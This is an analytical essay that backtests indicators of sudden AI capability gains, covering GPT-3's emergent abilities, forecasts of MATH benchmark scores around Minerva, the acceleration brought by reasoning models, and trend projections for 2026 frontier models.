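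*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) defines emergence by the failure of extrapolation, so an ability that improves smoothly doesn't count as emergent. It also describes a hypothetical world in which people only ever use large models, where every ability would be present from the start and nothing would seem to emerge. Whether an ability looks emergent therefore depends partly on which model sizes people test. OpenAI's smaller models increased in size by factors of 1.7 to 2.8, but the last step was a factor of 13, which must make the final rise in performance look more abrupt than it would have with models in between.

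In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, raised a different objection. It argued that the choice of score can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, the three found sharp jumps in all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while the probability that models gave to the correct tokens improved smoothly and predictably.

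Steady improvement at addition can produce a sudden jump in the exact-match score. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q⁵. As q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the exact-match score rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. Per-digit accuracy improves by the same amount at each step, but most of the gain in the exact-match score comes in the last one.

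Under this assumption, the few-shot scores on four-digit addition imply a digit accuracy of 27% at 6.7 billion parameters, 33% at 13 billion and 76% at 175 billion. A line through the first two predicts 56% for GPT-3, or an exact-match score of about 6%. That is four times the 1.4% forecast from the raw scores, but less than a quarter of the actual 25.5%. The calculation is crude, because carrying mistakes affect several digits at once and GPT-3 doesn't process numbers digit by digit. Still, it suggests that the scoring explains a good part of the suddenness of the jump, but perhaps not all of it.

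I think Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is more useful for forecasting jumps than as reassurance about them. A person who needs a correct sum has no use for one with four correct digits out of five, so the jump in exact-match scores is real for users even if the underlying change is gradual. Their argument implies that an alarm rule should track a graded score, extrapolate it, and work out what level the whole task requires. In the five-digit example, a forecaster could see digit accuracy climbing towards 87%, the level at which half the answers are exactly right, while the exact-match score was still near zero.

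This only helps with tasks someone has already chosen to watch. It also requires partial success to be informative about full success. On reversed words, the graded score might have risen just as smoothly without a model of any size OpenAI tried becoming able to do the task.

Researchers had not settled the matter by 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested, and much of the discussion in 2025 was about what counts as emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence*, for example, accepts at most that the models show emergent capability and denies that anyone has shown emergent intelligence, a distinction that makes no difference to a warning system. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is much more relevant. It claims to forecast emergence in advance, with calibrated intervals, certified false-alarm rates and a preregistered blind test, which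 are the right standards for a warning system. The forecasts are "per-seed", which suggests that they concern individual training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Such a method could help a developer monitor its own run, but an outsider in May 2020 would not have had a run to monitor.

### What each indicator gave notice of

About four months before GPT-3, the scaling law predicted that anyone willing to pay for 100 times more compute would get a substantially better language model. OpenAI then chose to use far more compute, and GPT-3's loss was close to the power law's prediction. An indicator that looks for departures from the trend would therefore not have raised an alarm.

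Task scores gave little warning of the jump. Published LAMBADA results pointed to modest gains and had persuaded some specialists that scaling was running out. LAMBADA did show the jump on the day of release, when GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. Anyone watching SuperGLUE for a new record would have missed it even then, because GPT-3 scored 71.8% on the official test set, far below the 89.0% of the best fine-tuned system. The leaderboard ranked systems by score, regardless of whether they had learned each task from thousands of examples or, like GPT-3, from 32. No time horizon was available either, since METR measured GPT-3's only years later.

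Neither indicator identified the abilities that would matter. A model with 21% lower loss might be able to add four-digit numbers but not reverse a word, or the other way around. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which particular technologies are behind it. To get warning of a particular ability, someone would have had to name it, build a test for it and run that test on a series of smaller models. OpenAI didn't publish such results for learning from examples in the prompt until it published GPT-3 itself.

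## Mathematics scores, 2022: a jump against forecasts recorded in advance

On 30 June 2022, Google published results for Minerva, a language model trained to do mathematics. It solved 50.3% of the problems on the MATH benchmark, where the previous record was about 7%. Ten months earlier, a group of forecasters had predicted that the best score on that date would be 12.7%. They recorded their predictions as numbers with ranges, so a backtest can compare the result with them directly. For AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3, a backtest has to use old scores and scattered remarks to reconstruct what people could have expected.

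### The benchmark and the contest

MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. The model has to answer without a list of options. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. When MATH appeared in early 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. MATH's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models.

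Jacob Steinhardt organised the forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind in August 2021. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group had helped to create MATH. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MATH, as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), a MATH result counted if a paper or a laboratory's official announcement reported it. Models could write out their working but could not train on the test problems.

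For MATH, the forecasters predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The actual scores were 50.3% in 2022 and 69.6% in 2023. AI Impacts' years-of-progress measure normally uses an earlier trend, which MATH lacked, but the forecasts can be used instead. They implied a score of 50.3% in about late May 2025, so Minerva reached it 2.9 years early.

The 2022 result, 50.3%, was far above the forecasters' 90% interval. If that interval left 5% on each side, they gave a score that high less than a 5% chance. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought even a score of 20% was extremely unlikely.

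Carelessness or poor tools probably don't fully explain the forecasters' error. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the record score would exceed 50% by 2026. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly high, and no machine-learning researcher seems to have published a more accurate one.

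The record of earlier forecasts also gave no clear reason to predict higher scores. A review of AI questions on Metaculus by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

### The other three benchmarks

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a video. The contest's version of CIFAR-10 measures how well a program classifies small pictures altered to mislead it.

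| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The forecasters did fairly well on vision but badly underestimated progress on the two language-model benchmarks. These two misses are not fully independent, since general progress in language models raises both scores. The MATH result alone would suggest that the forecasters were poor at forecasting overall, while an average over the four benchmarks would hide that they misjudged language models in particular.

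### What Minerva added

Google built Minerva by taking PaLM, its largest general language model at the time, and continuing its training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google kept the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often left out. Minerva also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows worked solutions and the model writes out its steps before answering. It generated many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, which is more likely to be right than the answer from a single attempt because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers.

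According to Steinhardt's figures, voting added almost 17 points, and the largest version of Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored about 7 points more than the one with 62 billion. With a single attempt at each problem and no voting, the smaller version still solved about 28% of the problems, more than twice the forecast. The forecast would therefore have been far too low even without voting or the largest model. The mathematical text, the written-out steps and PaLM's general ability must account for most of the remaining 21 points above the old record, though these figures don't show how much each contributed.

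### Whether a mechanical rule would have done better

In August 2021, a mechanical rule would have had almost no data to use. The only published MATH scores came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they gave a single record, which isn't enough to define a trend over time. A no-change forecast would have been 6.9%, which was off by 43.4 points, compared with 37.6 for the forecasters. Extrapolating from model size would also have suggested slow progress, as MATH's creators had pointed out.

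The forecasters' small advantage over the no-change rule depends on a single day. On 29 June 2022 the record was still about 7%, so "no change" was almost exactly right and the forecasters looked too optimistic. Minerva came out on the closing date, apparently by coincidence. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have counted as an overestimate, and the jump would have been a shock in 2023.

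Forecasters could have used other benchmarks as a guide. Scores on LAMBADA, the last-word test later used to evaluate GPT-3, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Assuming the same gain on MATH would have given a forecast of about 49%, which is almost exactly right. However, people raised this example only after Minerva, and a forecaster in 2021 would have needed a reason to choose LAMBADA over benchmarks on which scores rose slowly. Steinhardt reads a chart of many benchmarks as showing that scores often rise hugely at first and more slowly later. This pattern would have justified a much wider range for MATH, with perhaps a real chance of 50%, but hardly a central forecast that high.

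Someone who knew the methods might have been able to adjust the forecast. The contest's rules explicitly allowed written working, so its organisers had considered in 2021 that models might use it, and mathematical text was available to anyone who wanted to train on it. But Steinhardt dates the serious use of chain-of-thought prompting to PaLM, in April 2022, so the forecasters could not have seen its results. Nor could anyone outside the large laboratories know whether one of them would combine these methods in an expensive model and test it on MATH within the year.

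By April 2022, forecasters had better evidence. Chain-of-thought prompting had raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, by about 40 points. These problems are much easier than those in MATH, but the result was good reason to abandon the 12.7% forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

A larger collection of recorded forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, meaning generalists with strong records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities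 that the two groups had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' first three figures are not a serious failure, because events that a good forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. The superforecasters did worse, and both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad, the leading international contest for school students. Rapid progress in language models would tend to produce all four outcomes together, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. Treating them as independent would therefore understate the chance of all four, putting it at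 about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters had time to take Minerva into account, because the tournament continued for more than three months after its release. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) quotes a participant who cited the gap between Minerva's 50.3% and the forecast of 12.7% as a warning not to underestimate progress. In the first stage, the superforecasters had put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts after learning of Minerva, but not by enough.

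The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, but it removed 0.01 million. A general reluctance to predict technological change therefore doesn't explain their errors on AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a no-change rule or an extrapolation of the current trend. The group's median forecast did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend extrapolation. These results favour mechanical rules, but give only limited support for using them for early warning. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

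### Whether forecasters made a lasting correction

Some did, at least on the same benchmarks. In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour listing what might raise the scores over the next year, and he published his own forecasts. The table compares his forecasts with Hypermind's from the same month and with two mechanical rules. One rule, the straight line, extends the earlier pace, which Steinhardt put at 2.9 points a month on MATH and 1.2 on MMLU.

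| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Straight line | 85% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt reported that Metaculus's users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had corrected their forecasts considerably for MATH but not for MMLU, where the result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU forecast looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would have given 74.2%.

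The mechanical rules had more data by then, but the straight-line forecast was still 15 points too high on MATH. Steinhardt also tried a forecast in which progress continued at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%, very close to the result. The 60% was a guess about how benchmarks usually slow down, so the forecast's accuracy came as much from judgement as from the rule.

Two questions are weak evidence of forecasting skill, and the MATH result depended on a ruling about which methods were eligible. A version of GPT-4 set the official record. It would have scored about ten points higher with a better method of choosing among its solutions, but that method was ineligible because it used training data that the rules excluded. Had the score been near 80%, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts would have been too low on both benchmarks.

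The correction doesn't seem to have carried over to new tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a November and December 2025 survey of the institute's expert panel. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert appeared to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

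This looks similar to the MATH miss, but the evidence is much weaker. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% is five correct answers, and each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though no single model had solved more than one. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but it is very uncertain by how much.

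The record suggests that forecasters correct their estimates when they study a particular benchmark soon after missing it, but that many of them miss again on the next unfamiliar benchmark. A fixed upward adjustment might help, but it could not apply to every question, because the forecasts for altered pictures and climate technology were already too high.

### Forewarning and detection

The MATH forecasts did not predict the 2022 jump. Forecasters expected progress to speed up, but they did not expect a score of 50% until 2025. Minerva reached that score in 2022, so a reader who trusted the forecasts would have been less prepared for it than one who admitted not knowing when it would happen.

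The contest's other forecasts could have given a warning. DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU on 8 December 2021, already above the forecast for the following June. Its successor Chinchilla scored 67.5% on 29 March 2022, above the forecast's 90% interval. A rule that raised an alarm when a score passed the top of any recorded 90% interval would therefore have done so 93 days before Minerva. The alarm would have shown that language models were improving faster than forecast, but it would not have singled out mathematics. As with the AlexNet rule, nobody is known to have been using this rule at the time.

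The false-alarm rate of such a rule can be estimated in advance, which is an advantage over the alarms that might have worked for AlexNet and AlphaGo. If the intervals are well calibrated and leave a 5% probability above their upper bounds, each benchmark has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm in a given year even without unusual progress. With four independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% a year.

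Minerva's score exceeded the recorded forecast interval on the day Google published the result, so the jump was detected immediately but with a lead time of zero. The interval served as the threshold for detection, which two years of ImageNet scores could not provide.

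## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025: when the acceleration became visible

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Over the following year, the best scores in mathematics and programming rose faster than before. Outsiders learned of the AlexNet, AlphaGo and Minerva results on specific days, but this episode looks more like a slope jump, and analysts who fit trend lines to the data disagree by half a year or more about when it started.

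### How reasoning models work

Developers make a reasoning model by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to a language model's training. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programs with tests to pass, and writes out its working each time. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the working that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model writes a long stretch of working before each answer, so each answer takes more computation than an ordinary language model's. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text with its extended reasoning switched on.

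This change did not show up in training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. But on three math and science tests, the gain was about what would be expected from ten times as much training compute. Individual estimates vary widely, and the plausible range for the Claude models is 1 to 100 times. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues for historical compute growth of three to four times a year, so a tenfold gain would equal about two years of growth.

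The table shows how far the main early reasoning models were ahead of ordinary ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using Epoch AI's data from September 2026. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The older trend is Epoch AI's line through the ordinary models that set records from March 2023 to February 2025. It rises 6.4 points a year. The last two rows extend that line.

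| Released | Model | ECI score | Older trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.8 | 132.6 | 0.5 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 134.9 | 0.8 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 136.1 | 1.3 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 1.7 |

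OpenAI disclosed some of these results before it released the models. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its announcement of 12 September, already gave scores for the full o1, including 74% on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students. The ordinary model GPT-4o had scored 12%. OpenAI announced o3's first scores on 20 December 2024, four months before releasing the model.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

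Ho and colleagues' equation relates each benchmark score to the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, so they estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together. This works only because many models have scores on several benchmarks.

Suppose every slope is 1 and model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark, which puts its capability two units above that benchmark's difficulty. A scores 27% on a hard benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, one unit above its difficulty. B is therefore two units more capable than A.

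Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared errors. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. They also left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these would be poorly connected to the rest.

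The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This works fairly well on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, with an average R² of 0.71. But several Claude models did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken. So if developers shift their work towards skills that the benchmarks in the index favour, the shift can look like a change in general capability.

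### The forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date for the test, just before reasoning models appeared. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The test is pseudo real-time because the capability scores come from a fit that includes results from 2025.

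The size of the error depends heavily on where the line starts. Five models set records on Epoch AI's index between March 2023 and the end of August 2024, starting with GPT-4. A line fitted to all five models predicts a score of 131 for 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out with a score of 150. Without GPT-4, the prediction rises to 143. The record had barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so including it makes the trend almost flat. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had to decide whether that flat year was normal.

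### A break before the first reasoning model

Ho and colleagues also fitted two joined lines to the whole series. The best-fitting break came in April 2024, about five months before o1-preview. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and by 0.689 per year afterwards. Their formula for converting capability into time horizons gives doubling times of about 6.4 months before the break and 3.3 months afterwards.

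The second slope is 1.95 times the first. The alarm rule requires a ratio above 2, so it gave no alarm, even with more than a year of data on reasoning models. Under a strict backtest, this counts as a failure to detect the acceleration. The high threshold helps prevent false alarms, although the rule still gives some on simulated data.

Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on its rescaled index, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It found a break on 8 April 2024, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Most of the benchmark data are the same, so this is not independent confirmation. The date is also imprecise. When Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the fit, the 90% interval for the break ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1. A ratio of 1.95 is therefore almost no evidence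 that the true ratio was below 2.

The whole interval for the break, which ends on 19 August 2024, falls before the release of o1-preview. Reasoning models may still have been the cause, because the method could have made the break appear too early. The two lines have to meet at the break, so the fit can't represent a sudden rise in level. If capability jumps and then continues on a steeper line, the closest joined fit starts the steep line before the jump. Epoch AI's separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models show how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the ordinary one and rising about 7.8 points a year faster. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards. A jump in September could therefore produce an apparent break in spring, even if nothing unusual happened then.

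### The break in time horizons

METR's time horizons also appear to rise faster from 2024, but the first evidence was thin. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report of March 2025 suggested, based on only six data points, that horizons might now be doubling every three to five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives a long-run doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A later revision of the paper includes o3, which lies significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but one model isn't enough to tell whether horizons are growing faster or jumped once.

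Estimates of the date differ here too. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data puts the break in October 2024, with a 40% increase in pace. An independent reanalysis fitted two joined lines to METR's record-setting models thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The middle half of the break dates fell between roughly late February and early May 2024, but the 5th percentile was the beginning of 2023. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because each sample kept four-fifths of the same few models, which made the samples very similar.

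METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The estimate since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR concludes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The revised estimates show a noticeably stronger acceleration than anyone would have measured in 2025 from the same models.

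### Testing eight growth curves

Faster progress can be described by curves other than two joined lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning programs.

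The simplest of the eight curves is a single straight line. Another has separate lines for reasoning models and ordinary models. A third allows either one line or two lines with a break. The other five bend upwards, from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window that began with at least four or five points. Before seeing the results, it chose errors within six months of the end of the window as the main measure. To check whether data preparation affected the results, it used four versions of each series, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases of three large developers. It also checked whether leaving out single observations or short blocks of data changed which curve was best.

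Three of the four measures show strong evidence that progress accelerated rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their trend was two to three times as steep. Several upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact form of the acceleration remains uncertain.

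On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI offers this as a possible reason why progress did not speed up. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not show a moderate acceleration even if one had happened.

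### Why the winning curve was not available in mid-2024

Expanding windows keep later scores out of the fit, but the decision to separate reasoning models from ordinary ones still relies on hindsight. In June 2024, the starting point of Epoch AI's tests on the ECI, a forecaster had no reasoning models from which to fit a second line. The forecaster would also have needed to predict that reasoning models would soon become the most capable. Without that prediction, fitting separate lines gives the same forecast as fitting a single line to ordinary models.

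This is a case of hindsight contamination, which matters more for warning than for explanation. Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence that the distinction describes what happened, but it can't show that anyone could have used the distinction in time. Even after o1-preview came out, forecasters had to wait for more reasoning models before they could measure the slope of the trend.

The distinction between reasoning models and other models is also rather rough. For its September 2026 update, Epoch AI classified every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, but only seven of the models released before it. Epoch AI acknowledges in the April report that reinforcement learning, computation per answer and written reasoning all increased over the same few months, so the two groups differ in several ways.

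### What could have caused the acceleration

The most natural explanation for the acceleration is reinforcement learning on checkable problems, combined with longer reasoning before answering. This fits the sudden jump in performance with o1 and the concentration of gains in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers. In Epoch AI's comparison of paired models, about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

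The record of ordinary models is harder to fit into this account. Their best ECI score barely rose, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. By 22 October 2024, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised it to 134.3, a pace of about 12 points a year, close to the 14 points a year of the later reasoning models. The average of 6.4 points a year for ordinary models therefore combines a nearly flat year with a period of fast growth.

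Developers may have started using more reinforcement learning on programming before they released models that reason at length. Some observers suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was unusually good at software tasks. If developers did this, training on checkable problems would be the main cause of the acceleration, and long reasoning a later addition. Better training data could have had a similar effect. GPT-4 may also have been far ahead of its time, and some of the fast progress of 2024 may have been other developers catching up with it before continuing at a more normal pace. Data from five record-setting models, each with a score uncertain by several points, aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

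Measurement error may account for some of the break in time horizons. An interviewee from a leading AI laboratory in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called the figures from before 2024 "flaky", because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks. If those early horizons are wrong, the slope before the break is wrong too. However, Kwa and colleagues found that the trend for 2023 to 2025, measured without their set of very short tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. Flaws in METR's timings also can't explain the acceleration in the ECI, which doesn't use human completion times.

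For some time, it was unclear whether the acceleration would last. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 80% time horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and return to its earlier slope after o3. If so, reasoning models raised the trend without permanently changing its slope. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. It is therefore less certain that the slope increased than that the level did, especially for tasks that need reliable performance.

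### Answer-time computation as an early indicator

By September 2024, researchers had known for years that extra compute at answer time could replace some training compute. AlphaGo played better with more time per move, and voting among many solutions had added almost 17 points to Minerva's score on MATH. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones found that programs playing the board game Hex needed about one fifteenth as much compute during play to perform equally well if they were trained with about ten times more.

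The closest precedent for language models appeared in August 2024, five weeks before o1-preview. Charlie Snell and colleagues, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found that extra computation at answer time could let a small model beat one 14 times larger for the same total computation, but only on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on a project called Strawberry to improve its models' reasoning, which was a more specific clue about who might use such methods.

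These findings suggest an indicator that outsiders could have tracked, namely how many points an existing model gains on a benchmark when it gets ten times more computation per answer. A large gain would mean that developers could get higher scores without training a larger model. Unlike training compute, this indicator doesn't depend on company disclosures, because anyone with access to a model can have it attempt the same problem many times.

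Such an indicator would have captured only part of the jump. Based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with and without extended reasoning, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to extra computation per answer. If a tenfold gain is the product of two equal factors, each is about three. Experiments that drew more answers from existing models could reveal the gain from extra computation, but not what reinforcement learning would add to it.

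The alarm's timing also depends on how the rule is written. The rule "alarm when more computation per answer can replace a large amount of training compute" would have triggered in 2021 if it covered board games. For language models, that would have been a false alarm if the jump had to follow within a year. Restricted to language models, the rule could have triggered in August 2024, or as early as Minerva in 2022, depending on how large a gain it required. The August paper was a good reason to expect better performance from existing models, but a backtest can count it as a warning only if a rule was fixed beforehand, and no such rule is known.

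There was better warning of the progress that came after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* points out that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on initial training. More reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek's results, so developers could make large gains by increasing a still small budget. The essay gives this as part of Ege Erdil's reason for predicting that AI progress would speed up in 2025. He made the prediction after o1, too late to warn of the initial jump in capability, but he anticipated the rapid progress that followed.

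### When the data first supported an acceleration

A reader watching AIME could have detected a jump on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced the rise from 12% to 74%, but one mathematics contest was weak evidence about general progress. The index is less clear for that day. A line through the five earlier record-holders puts o1-mini 7.4 points above the forecast, well outside the 90% prediction interval of about ±3.6 points. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary model released twelve days later, nearly counts as exceptional by the same line. The flat year after GPT-4 seems to have made the line too low, so an alarm for o1-mini would have been correct, but partly because the forecast was too low.

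By 17 December 2024, the case for a jump in level was much stronger. The full o1 scored 142.7, about 3.5 points above the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction band for ordinary models, whereas o1-mini had been inside the band. Epoch AI fitted the band in 2026 and included ordinary models released up to February 2025, so nobody could have drawn it in December 2024. Still, o1's lead was large enough that it would probably also have scored above a band fitted to the models of the time.

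A faster pace took longer to establish because that required several models on the new trend. Three reasoning models had set records on the index by the end of March 2025. A line through them rises by 14 points a year, but its 90% interval runs from −15 to 44, too wide to show whether the pace had changed. Adding o3, released on 16 April, raises the slope to about 16 points a year and narrows the interval to between 7 and 24, just above the ordinary models' 6.4 points a year. The calculation ignores the uncertainty in the individual scores and in the older slope, so April 2025 is the earliest reasonable date for suspecting, but not confirming, a lasting acceleration. METR's figures also suggest April, since o3 was the model that stood significantly above METR's long-run trend.

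Many readers needed more evidence than this. Ho and colleagues' rule had still not raised an alarm as of December 2025. Early in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had METR's longest measured horizon, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* still described "ambiguity" about whether the recent doubling time was shorter than the long-run one. It raised its median guess for the horizon at the end of 2026 only from somewhat under 20 hours to 24. In April, Epoch AI described the evidence of acceleration as strong.

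Neither the ECI nor time horizons gave advance warning, and neither measure existed in 2024. Research on answer-time computation showed how a jump could happen, but not when it would happen or how large it would be. The jump showed up on a single benchmark as soon as o1-preview was released, and on a broad index about three months later. At best, the lasting increase in pace was detected about seven months after it began, or twelve months if it began in April 2024.

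## The frontier models of 2026: indicators published before the event

Epoch AI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had published trends before the two most discussed models of 2026 appeared. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with striking hacking abilities, on 7 April but did not release it to the public. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A backtest can extend each published trend to those dates and compare the projection with the actual result, without having to reconstruct what an indicator would have shown.

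### Four indicators and what their trends implied

| Indicator | Forecast from the earlier trend | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 167 on 3 September | 167 (Astra) | On trend |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 12 to 15 hours on 7 April | At least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) | Impossible to say |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Doubling every 4.7 months | Substantially faster | Above trend |
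| ARC-AGI-3 | None, since the test was new in March | 0.50% in March, 62.7% in September (Astra) | Depends on the scale |

The ECI forecast uses Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data up to December 2025, which rises 15.5 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so 1.07 years of growth at that pace gives a forecast of 166.6. The forecast's small miss is partly luck, because individual scores are uncertain by several points, but Astra was clearly not a jump on this index.

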